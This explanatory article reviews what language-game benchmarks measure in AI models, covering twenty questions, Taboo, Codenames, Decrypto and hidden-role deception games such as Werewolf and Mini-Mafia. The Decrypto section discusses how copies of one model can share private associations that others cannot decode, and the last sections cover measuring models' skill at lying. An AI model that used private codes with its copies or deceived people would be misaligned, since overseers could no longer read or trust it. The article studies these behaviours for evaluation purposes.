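A question's expected information gain is how hard its answer is to predict, minus how hard the answer would still be to predict for someone who knew the secret. "Would it make a good present?" may get a yes half the time, so the first term is high. But if the answer is just as unpredictable once we know that the secret is, say, a sextant, the question gives us no information. According to Choudhury and colleagues, earlier methods similar to theirs left out the second term by assuming that each secret fixes the answer. BED-LLM keeps the second term and chooses questions by expected gain, and it was substantially better at finding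 the secret than previous approaches. This is some evidence that choosing questions by expected gain helps.

### Guessing a city with and without the list

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had models guess one of the world's 40 most populous cities within 30 turns. One model asked questions, a second answered, and a third crossed off the cities each answer ruled out, so the researchers could calculate the realised gain of each turn. Each city was the secret three times, making 120 games per setting. In half the settings the guesser saw the remaining cities before every question, and in the other half it saw only the conversation. Some guessers wrote out their reasoning before asking.

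| Guesser | Written reasoning | Wins, list shown | Turns, list shown | Wins, list hidden | Turns, list hidden | Bits gained, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 100% | 9.33 | 81% | 18.65 | 5.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on language games | No | 100% | 9.57 | 78% | 17.18 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 16.02 | 8% | 29.60 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 8.86 | 94% | 15.82 | 5.32 |
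| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 100% | 7.95 | 10% | 29.13 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 100% | 7.12 | 93% | 14.88 | 5.11 |

When the list of cities was visible, the best guesser averaged 7.12 turns. A perfect player who could ask any question would average 5.8, counting the turn in which it names the city, so there was little room to improve. Hiding the list roughly doubled the length of the game even for the guessers that still usually won. The two Qwen models that didn't write out their reasoning almost never won once the list was hidden.

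Qwen3-8B gives clearer evidence of the effect of written reasoning than the two 30B rows, because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, whereas the 30B rows are separately trained versions. With the list hidden, its win rate rose from 8 percent without written reasoning to 94 percent with it. But Llama won 81 percent of its games without written reasoning, so a model can play well from memory without it.

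The loss may reflect more than the difficulty of keeping forty candidates in mind. In the hidden setting, the guesser's printed instructions mention a secret city but not that it is among the forty largest, so the guesser has to consider every city in the world. Learning that the city is in Nigeria may leave one candidate on the researchers' list but dozens for the guesser. The figure of 5.32 bits applies only to someone who knows the list.

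Even so, the bits help distinguish failing to narrow the list of cities from failing to name the right one once the list is short. Qwen3-8B without reasoning gathered 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which leaves about 1.3 cities on the list, but it won only 8 percent of its games. Qwen3-30B Instruct won about as rarely, but it gathered only 3.81 bits, which typically left about three cities. The smaller model's questions narrowed the list enough to win, but it mostly failed to name the city. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they tell the guesser to avoid questions that reveal the target, and naming the target is the only way to win.

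Pedrozo and colleagues also examined the questions that the reasoning models considered but didn't ask. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered about ten questions per turn and chose the best one 19 percent of the time. The 30B model considered about eight and chose the best one 25 percent of the time. These rates don't necessarily show poor judgement, because "best" here means the highest realised gain, which depends on the answer. With the list in view, the 30B model's best options averaged 1.40 bits, more than the expected gain from any yes-or-no question, so nobody could have picked them reliably without already knowing the answers.

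### Questions that need more than a yes or no

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) dropped the restriction to yes-or-no questions. The guesser had 50 turns to identify a secret everyday object and could ask anything except, in effect, "What is the object?" It had no list of candidates. Each setting used the same 858 objects, with one game per object.

Without a list, there is no obvious way to calculate information gain, so the researchers tried two methods. One uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that a knife is sharp. After each answer, a program finds facts that resemble the answer and keeps only the objects to which at least one of those facts applies. The gain is log2 of the ratio between the number of objects before the answer and the number after it. This is the ordinary fall in entropy, but the calculation depends on ConceptNet having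 the relevant facts.

The other measure, which they call Bayesian, follows properties instead of objects. A separate model reads each answer and gives scores between −1 and 1 to properties such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". The program multiplies each property's current weight by e raised to its score, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If b(c) is the old weight of property c and b′(c) the new one, then

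gain = Σ b′(c) log(b′(c) / b(c))

Games were 43 percent shorter when the Bayesian gain was one standard deviation higher, and 19 percent shorter when the ConceptNet measure was one standard deviation higher. Both figures come from a statistical model of how long it takes to find the object. The model's coefficient for Bayesian gain is −0.57, and e^−0.57 is about 0.57, so these games were 57 percent as long.

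The Bayesian measure predicts better, but it records how far the weights moved, not how much uncertainty fell, so it is hardly information gain in the usual sense. If two properties with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 swap weights, the gain is about 2.5 bits, although the entropy is unchanged.

New properties cause a bigger distortion. The printed formula gives each new property an old weight of 10^−12 to avoid dividing by zero. If an answer introduces one new property with a score of 0.9, that property takes 71 percent of the total weight and the answer earns about 27 bits, although identifying one of the 858 objects takes only 9.7. If the software follows the formula, the measure mostly reflects whether answers introduce new properties. That would still predict the length of a game, since a guesser who keeps asking about the same things learns of few new properties, but the 43 percent does not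 measure the value of learning more bits about the object.

The experiments in which the researchers restricted the questions are more convincing, because they changed what the guesser did instead of comparing games that also differed in other ways. The guesser was Llama 3.3 70B in all of them, and it could always make a direct guess.

| Permitted questions | Games won | Average questions in won games |
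|---|---|---|
| Any | 39.4% | 23.3 |
| Yes-or-no only | 32.1% | 25.0 |
| Attributes only, such as size or material | 35.8% | 23.6 |
| Function only | 31.0% | 24.3 |
| Location only | 18.4% | 24.5 |
| Any, but never the same type twice running | 80.0% | 12.6 |
| Open-ended only | 97.4% | 8.3 |

Location questions run out quickly, while an object has many attributes to ask about. The large improvement from two of the restrictions is more surprising. Without restrictions, Llama asked open-ended questions only 5.9 percent of the time and tended to get stuck in a series, asking whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Forbidding two questions of the same type in a row doubled its win rate. The 39.4 percent therefore reflects Llama's habits at least as much as its ability.

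The restriction also changed the ranking of the models. When the models could choose their questions freely, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won 74.1 percent of its games, GPT-4o 64.1 percent and Llama 39.4 percent. When they could ask only open-ended questions, GPT-4o won 98.5 percent, Llama 97.4 percent and Gemini 87.3 percent, so Gemini fell from first to last. Two volunteers who were new to the game won 88.8 percent under the standard limit of 50 turns.

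Some of the improvement from open questions probably comes from the answerer. "Is it made of metal?" requires the guesser to think of metal, but "What is it used for?" lets the answerer decide how much to reveal. Hutson and colleagues show that a model can learn a lot by asking open questions, which is useful to know about an assistant, but a yes-or-no game better tests whether the model can divide up the possibilities on its own.

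### Separating the questions from the conclusion

Qwen3-8B's trouble with naming cities suggests that a model's skill at asking questions can differ from its skill at drawing conclusions from the answers. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Its suite of tasks, MT-InfoSeek, includes a game of twenty questions with 111 common animals, places, foods and objects as secrets, and another with 200 assorted things. The answerer is also a model, and it can decline to give a plain yes or no if neither would be right.

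After each game, the researchers replay the questions over a fixed pool of candidates, 405 of them for the common secrets. A model answers each question for every candidate. The program then multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.98 if its answer matches the real one, by 0.02 if it contradicts the real one, and by 0.5 if the question has no clear answer for that candidate, and rescales the probabilities. One mistaken answer therefore doesn't rule a candidate out. GameArena's replay asks the guesser for its own candidates, whereas this one uses the researchers' pool and probabilities, so it doesn't measure what the guesser believed but does evaluate every guesser's questions by the same method.

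The main score for a question is its normalised expected gain, which is the expected gain divided by the current entropy. To check this score, the researchers showed an annotator 200 pairs of questions, each with the conversation so far and the candidates. In 76.5 percent of the pairs, the annotator thought the higher-scoring question would narrow down the candidates more.

The normalisation is meant to make late questions comparable with early ones, when there is more uncertainty to remove, but it overcorrects, so late questions score higher for equally even splits. With 405 equally likely candidates, an even split removes 12 percent of the entropy. With four left it removes half, and with two left it removes all of it. A guesser's average therefore depends on how far its games get as well as how well it divides the candidates.

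These are the results with GPT-5-mini as the answerer:

| Guesser | Wins, common | Normalised gain, common | Wins, things | Normalised gain, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 0.205 | 42.0% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7% | 0.177 | 33.0% | 0.205 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.3% | 0.203 | 38.0% | 0.183 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 27.9% | 0.167 | 26.5% | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 22.5% | 0.156 | 13.5% | 0.156 |
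| gpt-oss-20B | 17.1% | 0.156 | 11.0% | 0.164 |

The researchers had newer models, such as GPT-5.6, but used them only to check the answers, so these win rates are no guide to the best guessers of late 2026. What they do show is that similar questions can lead to different results. On the common secrets, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had almost the same gain, but GPT-5 won 12 points more. On the things, gpt-oss-20B asked slightly better questions than Qwen3-30B by this measure and won less than half as often. (The pool for the things has only 188 candidates for 200 secrets, so unless some secrets repeat, at least twelve are missing from it.)

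Entropy fell quickly in the first turns of most games and then levelled off. A broad question, such as whether the secret is alive, separates large groups of candidates. Once only similar candidates remain, the guesser needs a detail that distinguishes them, but many late questions had no clear answer for those candidates. At the end of GPT-5's games with common secrets, the average entropy still corresponded to about three or four equally likely candidates.

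Qwen3-4B failed in different ways in individual games. In one, it found the right kind of thing but couldn't distinguish the secret from similar things. In another, it kept asking about materials and chemistry when it needed to ask what the object was for. Both failures came from the questions it chose. In a third game, the answers pointed to a bear-like animal, but the model lost track of that evidence and went back to candidates that didn't fit.

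Huang and colleagues measured this last kind of failure on its own with a method they call trace transfer. They took finished dialogues, replaced the original guesser with a series of other models, and asked each one to name the secret. Every model read the same questions and answers, so any difference between them must come from how they interpreted the evidence. Stronger models named the secret more reliably. Some of the lost games must therefore have contained enough evidence for a stronger model to win.

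Trace transfer removes the choice of questions from the comparison, but it doesn't isolate inference, since a reader who knows more about animals or has a better sense of what people choose as secrets will also do better. The reverse experiment would give one reader dialogues by different guessers and rank the guessers' questioning by how well the reader did with each one's dialogues. The replay over a fixed pool comes close to this, but uses the researchers' probabilities instead of a reader.

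The same suite includes logic puzzles in which the separation is cleaner. The model gets rules about someone called Alice and has to decide whether a statement about her is true, but some of the facts it needs are missing, up to three in the hardest puzzles. When given the missing facts, Qwen3-30B Thinking answered 97.6 percent of the puzzles correctly. When it had to ask for them one at a time, it collected enough to decide whether the statement was true in only 27.5 percent of games.

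It still gave the right answer in 61.8 percent of them, because a guess between two possible answers is often right. Part of the problem was that it answered too soon. When the researchers rejected any answer given before the third question, the share of games with enough evidence rose from 27.5 to 53.2 percent. An ordinary question set would have recorded only the 97.6 percent.

### How the choice of secrets affects the score

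All these averages depend on which secrets the evaluator picks, and they can hide a few secrets that take many questions to find. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) considers uses such as medical diagnosis, where taking far too many questions to identify one rare disease may matter more than a good average. It assumes an opponent who knows the guesser's strategy and picks the secret that strategy will take longest to find.

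If the guesser may ask any yes-or-no question, including "Is it one of these 64?", splitting 2^k candidates evenly each time takes exactly k questions, and no strategy has a better worst case. If only certain questions are allowed, choosing among them at random can lower the average number needed when an opponent picks the candidate. Suppose there are three candidates and three questions, and the answer to each question is no for a different candidate and yes for the other two. A guesser who always starts with the same question will always need two, because the opponent avoids the candidate that question would identify at once. A guesser who picks the first question at random has a one-in-three chance of finishing after one question, so the average falls to 5/3.

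Their method has a model propose a few questions, looks some turns ahead and calculates how often to choose each one. The table compares it with asking the model directly for its next question, and with an earlier method, Uncertainty of Thought, which assumes all secrets are equally likely and picks questions by expected gain. The figures are the number of turns taken on the hardest secret, with GPT-4.1 as the model.

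| Secrets | log2 of their number | Game of Thought | Uncertainty of Thought | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common items | 7.1 | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 128 items, mostly animals | 7.0 | 11.8 | 13 | 16.2 |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 4.6 | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 100 diseases | 6.6 | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| 59 car faults | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

Choosing questions by expected gain is not the best way to keep games short when the secret is difficult, and for the breeds it did worse than the model alone. The two methods had about the same average game length for the diseases. Cui and colleagues put the gap to the theoretical optimum at around two to three turns, but for the diseases even their own method took 5.6 turns more than the optimum.

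The researchers suspect that natural questions that split the items evenly are hard to find. In the second set, 96 of the 128 items are animals, so "Is it an animal?" leaves 96 candidates three times out of four. When told to split the items as evenly as possible, some models asked whether the name began with a letter from A to M. Such a question can be excellent by expected gain, even though it only requires knowing how to spell the items. The researchers told the models to avoid these questions, which made the game more realistic but moved it further from the theoretical optimum.

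An evaluator can also choose secrets that are hard to ask about without specialist knowledge. *GuessArena* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to extract terms from documents about finance, healthcare, manufacturing, information technology and education, and has a deck of 30 cards for each field. The guesser sees the whole deck. The finance terms include "non-performing loan ratio" and "financial inclusion". Asking whether the secret card relates to risk management helps only a guesser who knows which terms do.

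The final score is the average of three parts. If t is the number of turns the model took and r the number a random guesser needs, they are

accuracy = correct guesses / all guesses

efficiency = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − r)/r))

knowledge = exp(−max(0, (t − r)/r))

The knowledge part of the score is calculated only from turn counts, so it equals 1 for any guesser at least as fast as the random one, whatever it knows. A guesser that always names the right card but takes as long as the random one would get 1, 0.5 and 1 on the three parts, for a score of 0.83. The nine models' averages over the five fields ranged from 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.91 for OpenAI's o1. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 0.82, both scored below that hypothetical guesser.

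Comparing scores across decks is a better way to look for gaps in knowledge. GPT-4o scored 0.92 in information technology and 0.85 in finance, while o1 scored 0.88 and 0.92. If the finance deck were simply harder, both models should have done worse on it. This suggests that the models know different things, although 30 cards per field is a small sample.

Yu and colleagues also told the models to reason step by step, expecting this to help the weaker reasoners. Llama's healthcare score rose from 0.78 to 0.82, which they take as a sign that the game detects differences in reasoning. But the same instruction lowered Llama's scores in finance and education, so the healthcare gain may be partly due to chance.

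## What do word-description games measure?

Unlike twenty questions, where the guesser chooses what to find out, a word-description game has another player supply the clues. The guesser has to work out which word would have led that player to give them. This is a search for the best explanation, like asking why Carl left the store frustrated, so it makes sense that GameArena classed Taboo as abduction. But the result depends on both players, because the guesser can only reason from the clues it gets.

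### An episode of cooperative Taboo

Clembench, the benchmark that Schlangen and colleagues maintain, includes the cooperative version of Taboo. The describer receives a secret word and three related words, and may not use any of the four or any part or variant of them. The guesser makes one guess after each clue, and both players win if it names the word within three guesses. The describer is told that using a forbidden word loses the game.

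The Game Master, the program that passes messages between the players, also checks that clues begin with "CLUE:" and guesses with "GUESS:". The table breaks down the episode about "ugly". Its first two turns also occurred in a real game in which Llama 3.1 405B played both roles.

| Turn | Message | What the player has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, describer | "Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression" | Know what the word means and express it without the forbidden words |
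| 2, guesser | "Eyesore" | Find a word that would explain the clue |
| 3, describer | It is more a quality than a nuisance | Work out why the guess was wrong and how the secret differs from it |
| 4, guesser | "Ugly" | Combine the two clues and give up the first guess |

"Eyesore" is a sensible guess because "something" suggests a noun. The third turn is the most demanding because the describer has to work out how the guesser understood the first clue. Another paraphrase of "ugly" might not have made "eyesore" seem any less likely.

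The first clue also contains "pleasing", which is part of the forbidden word "displeasing". On a strict reading of the rules, the describer had already lost, but the Game Master passed the clue on. How well a model appears to follow the rules therefore depends partly on how carefully the program checks the clues.

Many episodes end within two turns. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, described "winter" as "Time of year with shortest days and lowest temperatures", and the guesser got it immediately. That clue is nearly a dictionary definition, and going from a definition to the word takes vocabulary but little of what Peirce meant by framing a hypothesis.

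The guesser's instructions in that episode don't mention forbidden words either. People playing Taboo know that the describer has to avoid the obvious words, so they can learn something from a strangely roundabout clue. A model given only these instructions would have to recognise the game before it could do the same.

### What a win means when the players are opponents

In clembench's cooperative game, a guesser that says the target word, such as "ugly", in the fourth turn wins. In GameArena's version, the opponent tries to get the model to say the word, and a model that says it can avoid losing only by recognising it as the target. A guesser that says nothing useful until the turns run out loses in clembench but wins in GameArena, so some models won there without knowing the word.

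*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compromises between the two in the adversarial game it uses for training. The defender wins only by announcing the right word before being tricked into saying it. If neither player succeeds, the game is a tie, so refusing to talk still avoids a loss but no longer earns a win.

The clues also differ. A cooperative describer tries to help the guesser, who can take each clue at face value. An opponent might ask about breakfast foods to get the model to say "eggs" without noticing that it is the target word, so the model has to infer why the question was asked. A cooperative win is better evidence that the guesser identified the word, but the adversarial game requires more inference about the other player's intent.

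### How clembench combines rule-following and skill

clembench gives a model two scores for each game. As *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) defines them, Played is the percentage of episodes that the evaluator did not mark as aborted, and Quality is the task score on the episodes that remain. The benchmark averages each over all its games and multiplies the averages:

clemscore = average Played × average Quality / 100

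For a single game, this is the same as giving every aborted episode a zero. Suppose two models each play 20 episodes of Taboo, and every correct guess comes after the first clue and earns 100. Model A finds the word whenever it follows the format, but in eight episodes it writes "I think it's winter" instead of "GUESS: winter", and the Game Master aborts the episode. Its Played score is 60 and its Quality is 100, so it gets 60. Model B always follows the format but finds only 14 of the 20 words. Its Played score is 100 and its Quality is 70, so it gets 70, ten points more than Model A, even though Model A is better at guessing.

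Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, ran 14 clembench games in 30 languages with nine models. Besides Taboo, the games include finding an object through yes-or-no questions, negotiating over a set of items and exploring a map. These are the English results, published in August 2026:

| Model | Played | Quality | clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 93.6 | 91.8 |
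| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1 | 89.6 | 84.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 91.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.4 | 74.3 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.1 | 74.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 83.9 | 66.3 | 55.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79.5 | 68.7 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75.1 | 67.5 | 50.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 53.4 | 40.1 | 21.4 |

Nemotron, GLM and DeepSeek have practically the same Quality, and their order comes entirely from how many episodes they completed. Qwen has lower Quality than both Mistral and Gemma but ranks above them. (The researchers ran each language only once, so a gap of one point means little.)

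Format can matter more than anything else for very small models. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen3.5-2B completed 28.57 percent of its episodes with a Quality of 41.70, for a clemscore of 11.91. Completing every episode at the same Quality would have more than tripled the score. But Quality might have fallen, because the episodes a model finishes may be the easier ones.

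The clemscore combines the two deliberately. The clembench web page, *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, presents it as an indicator of how well a model follows detailed instructions and pursues a goal in conversation, both reasonable things to want from an assistant. The Quality score on Taboo is more relevant to abduction than the clemscore, which also covers thirteen other games and the model's punctuation.

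### People and models on the same four games

Schlangen and colleagues report a study in which people played 10 to 15 episodes of each of four games. The participants always followed the format, so their Played score was 100. They averaged 80.5 on Taboo and 86.93 across all four games. The best model on the leaderboard in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 82.23 in Quality on the same games.

The 2026 results allow a rough update. In Wordle, the player guesses a five-letter word from feedback on the letters. In the drawing game, one player instructs the other to reproduce a grid. In the reference game, one player describes a grid so that the other can pick it out.

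| Game | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 72 | 64 | 56 |
| Taboo | 80.5 | 95 | 98 |
| Drawing | 95.2 | 100 | 45 |
| Reference | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 86.93 | 89.75 | 74.75 |

GPT-5.4 is now ahead of the human average, and both models are well ahead on Taboo. The comparison is rough because the 2026 benchmark used new word lists and settings, and Hakimov and colleagues didn't test people. Claude's drawing score of 45 also may not reflect its ability well, since it scored 95 when it played in German.

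The best models score close to the maximum on Taboo in English. Nemotron also scored 98 and GLM 92, although DeepSeek and Qwen both scored 72. Each model played only 20 episodes, so every score would be a multiple of five if the game counted only wins. A score of 98 must therefore include partial credit, presumably for needing more than one guess. If a correct second guess earns half marks, a guesser with 98 got 19 words from the first clue and one from the second. Models that score this high rarely guess wrong, so the game hardly tests whether they can recover from a wrong guess, which was the most interesting part of the episode about "ugly".

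Changing the language can also make the game harder, but for a different reason. Nemotron scored 98 in English, 98 in Chinese and 7 in Irish. The steps from clue to word are the same in all three, so the drop must come from the model's weaker knowledge of Irish or from trouble with the translated format. Claude scored 85 in Irish, so the game was playable in that language. A low Taboo score is weak evidence of poor abduction unless the model clearly knows the vocabulary.

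### Describing and guessing are different skills

The describer has to choose features that distinguish the secret word from similar ones, predict how the guesser will interpret them, and avoid the words that come to mind first. The guesser has to search its vocabulary for a word that fits and revise its guess when told it was wrong. The guesser's task is abductive, and the describer also does some abduction when it infers from a wrong guess how the guesser interpreted the description.

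When one model plays both roles, a failed episode doesn't show which role the model played badly. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, separated the roles by splitting clembench transcripts and training a model on one role at a time. They found several cases in which training on a different game improved performance more than training on the game itself. Training on grid and spatial games even improved performance on purely verbal games such as Taboo. One possible reason is that all the games require a model to keep to a format and follow a conversation, so practising either skill would raise a Taboo score without improving any skill specific to words.

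Changing one player while keeping the other separates the roles more directly. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Say It!* with 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo, each with five forbidden words. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20B, wrote only one description of up to 30 words for each card. When told which words to avoid, Gemma followed the rules on 91.2 percent of the cards, and gpt-oss on 97.4 percent when it could reason first.

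People who read descriptions written under these instructions guessed only 23.4 percent of the words. When people described other cards for each other, they guessed 95 percent of the words from spontaneous descriptions and 85 percent from carefully written ones. However, 18 percent of the spontaneous descriptions contained a forbidden word or a word closely related to one. A test that scored only rule-following would have ranked gpt-oss above the people, even though the people's descriptions were far easier to understand.

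The models' caution may have been part of the problem. In another condition, the researchers used software, instead of the instructions, to block forbidden words as the model wrote. People then guessed 38.1 percent. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model becomes vague when told to avoid certain words, whereas blocking a word leads it to paraphrase more precisely.

The paper also concludes that models are weak guessers, but its evidence for this is less convincing. The researchers asked the models to guess the word, but didn't let them write out an answer. They checked whether the start of the secret word was among the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model ranked as most likely to come next after the description. This gives a reasoning model such as gpt-oss no chance to reason. Gemma didn't rank the right token first for any of the 159 human descriptions, though it ranked it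 second for some. Perhaps it often ranked first a word that wasn't a guess, such as "a" or "the".

### One clue for several words

The describer matters more in Codenames. Two teams share a list of words, and only the describers know which words belong to which team. A describer gives a one-word clue that should lead its partner to several of their team's words and none of the others. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2025) proposes the game as a test of language understanding and of reasoning about what other players know and believe.

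*Playpen* (2025) prints a clembench game that shows why choosing a clue is difficult. The describer's nine words included "couch" and "stool", while "table" belonged to the other team. "Seat" would be a better clue for "couch" and "stool" than "furniture", an obvious choice that also fits "table". Giving a separate clue for each word is safer but slow, and the team loses if the other team finds all of its own words first. The team also loses immediately if the guesser picks the "kill" word.

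Models that do well at Taboo don't always do well at Codenames. In tests by Hakimov and colleagues on the English version of Codenames, GPT-5.4 scored 86, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55, and Nemotron, which had tied with Claude on Taboo, scored 14. A good definition is enough for most Taboo words. In Codenames, the describer may need a clue for "couch and stool but not table", which has no definition, so it has to judge which association will seem strongest to its partner.

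Some of the lost points may again be due to format. In the *Playpen* episode, the describer's targets were "hail" and "mountain", but its partner answered "hail" and "storm", and "storm" was the clue itself. The penalty for an invalid reply depends on the harness. It can abort a clembench episode, but in a Codenames game printed in *MINDGAMES* (2026), when a player gave no valid guess, its team lost only the rest of the turn.

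### Private associations between two copies of one model

A describer that chooses clues by predicting how its partner will respond has an unfair advantage if the partner is a copy of itself. The copy will probably make the same unusual associations, so the pair can get a high score with clues that wouldn't help another model or a person.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) demonstrated an extreme form of this with very simple players. In Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice gets a three-digit code and gives one hint per digit. For the code 2-3-4 she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both try to work out the code from the hints, but Eve can't see the keywords. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses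 right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob will understand but Eve won't.

The simple players use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Alice picks a hint at random from the K nouns most similar to the keyword, after discarding any that are more similar to another keyword. Bob matches each hint to the keyword it most resembles. If he uses the same embedding as Alice, he will choose the right keyword, because she has already discarded the hints that would lead him to a different one.

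That check can fail when Bob's embedding differs from Alice's. Suppose Alice's embedding gives "altitude" a similarity of 0.21 to "plane" and 0.19 to "star", so she considers it a valid hint for "plane". If Bob's embedding gives 0.18 and 0.20, he chooses "star". For close associates such as "airport", the margins are wide and both embeddings agree. When K was small, pairs coordinated well whichever embeddings they used, but Eve could intercept their hints more easily. Once K exceeded 128, pairs with the same embedding played very well, but most games between players with different embeddings ended in misunderstanding.

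Copies of a language model are not in quite the same position, since they learned their associations from a great deal of human writing and can reason about whether a clue is too obscure. Still, the embedding players show that self-play scores alone can't rule out a private code. Testing for one requires mixed pairs. Let s(A, B) be the score when model A describes and model B guesses. The benefit of playing with a copy is then

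self-play bonus = [s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

If each score is the describer's skill plus the guesser's skill, the bonus is zero, because each model describes once and guesses once in both the same-model pairs and the mixed pairs, so their skills cancel out. Suppose the models score 90 and 70 with copies of themselves and 65 in both mixed pairs. The bonus is then 15 points, which the models' separate skills at describing and guessing can't explain.

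A model that guesses the secret word from its own descriptions more often than another model does may just be better at guessing. In the Italian study, the secret word was among Gemma's ten most likely tokens for 11.3 percent of the descriptions Gemma had written under instruction, and among gpt-oss's ten for 3.6 percent of the same descriptions. But Gemma also did better than gpt-oss on the descriptions gpt-oss had written, so the difference may only mean that Gemma was the better guesser by this measure.

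Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which teams of people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve, and found that the language models of 2025 played worse than people. The models also did worse than the embedding players, which can only compare lists of numbers.

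## What do deception games measure?

In Decrypto, Alice hides her meaning from Eve but never has to say anything false. In Werewolf, Mafia and similar party games, some players can hardly win without lying. Researchers use these games to test how well a language model lies and how well it notices when others lie. GameArena's Bluffing tests only how well the model notices lies, because a person makes the statement and the model judges it.

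### Hidden roles, discussion and a vote

*WOLF* (2025), by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, uses a typical version of Werewolf with eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. The werewolves know each other, but the rest know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the doctor chooses someone to protect, and the seer learns one player's role. Each day the survivors discuss what happened and can exile a player by majority vote. The villagers' side wins when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

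Mafia is much the same game, with mafiosi instead of werewolves and a detective instead of the seer. Other games add roles and powers, but they keep a small group of liars who know who is on which side, a larger group who don't, and a vote that includes both groups.

A werewolf has to lie and keep its story consistent as the others question it, while a villager has to detect the lie. The seer has to convince the others of true information. That can be hard, because a werewolf may claim to be the seer too, and a seer who speaks up early is likely to be the next victim. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

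### How a team can win by playing badly

A game's result is weak evidence about any one of these abilities. *hidden role games as a trusted model eval*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case from One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short variant in which some players can swap others' roles and the group votes only once. GPT-5-mini played all five seats. Alice, who had stolen a werewolf's card during the night, told everyone halfway through the discussion that she was now a werewolf. Another player then named the two who had started as werewolves. The group nevertheless voted out Charlie, who was on the villagers' side, and the werewolves won.

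Partly because of such results, *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) objects to scoring players by wins or survival time. A player with strong teammates can win despite poor decisions, and a werewolf can survive by only repeating what the villagers say.

The roles also give one side an advantage before anyone speaks. Take the eight-player game above, and suppose that the werewolves kill someone every night and the group exiles a player at random every day. Seven players remain on the first day. If the first exile hits a werewolf, which happens two times in seven, the villagers go on to win 7 games in 15. Otherwise they win 2 in 15. Their overall chance is

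(2/7) × (7/15) + (5/7) × (2/15) = 8/35 ≈ 0.23

so the werewolves win 77 percent of the time without having to persuade anybody. In the games that Agarwal and colleagues ran, the werewolves won 70 out of 100, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. A win rate of 70 percent therefore doesn't require any skill at lying.

The simplest remedy is to report each side separately. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives each model one rating as a werewolf and another as a villager. Separate figures can show differences that an overall rating does not show. On Clocktower Radio, a website where models play a more elaborate game called Blood on the Clocktower, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same overall rating, 1747 and 1743. Kimi won 76 percent of its games on the good side and 74 percent on the evil side, while MiMo won 88 and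 58 percent. They had played only 34 and 26 matches, so chance may explain some of the difference.

A win rate for one side still depends on several players. The good side's 88 percent reflects both how well they found out the truth and how well they got others to accept it.

### Mini-Mafia: one player for each ability

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) simplified Mafia so that each ability belongs to one player. Mini-Mafia has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors each speak twice, in random order, and then vote in secret on whom to arrest. If the detective and the mafioso vote for each other, the surviving villager's vote decides the game.

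The paper's model gives each player one number: m for the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d for the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v for the villager's skill at detecting the lie. If p is the probability that the mafioso wins, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Costa and Vicente based this formula on three assumptions. For a given villager, only the difference in skill between the mafioso and the detective matters. If the two are equally skilled, the villager's choice is no better than a coin toss. The same is true if v is zero, meaning that the villager is insensitive to what the others say. The product v × (m − d) is the simplest expression that satisfies all three assumptions.

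| Who is more convincing | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detective, by 1 | Mafioso wins 50% | 27% | 12% |
| The mafioso, by 1 | Mafioso wins 50% | 73% | 88% |

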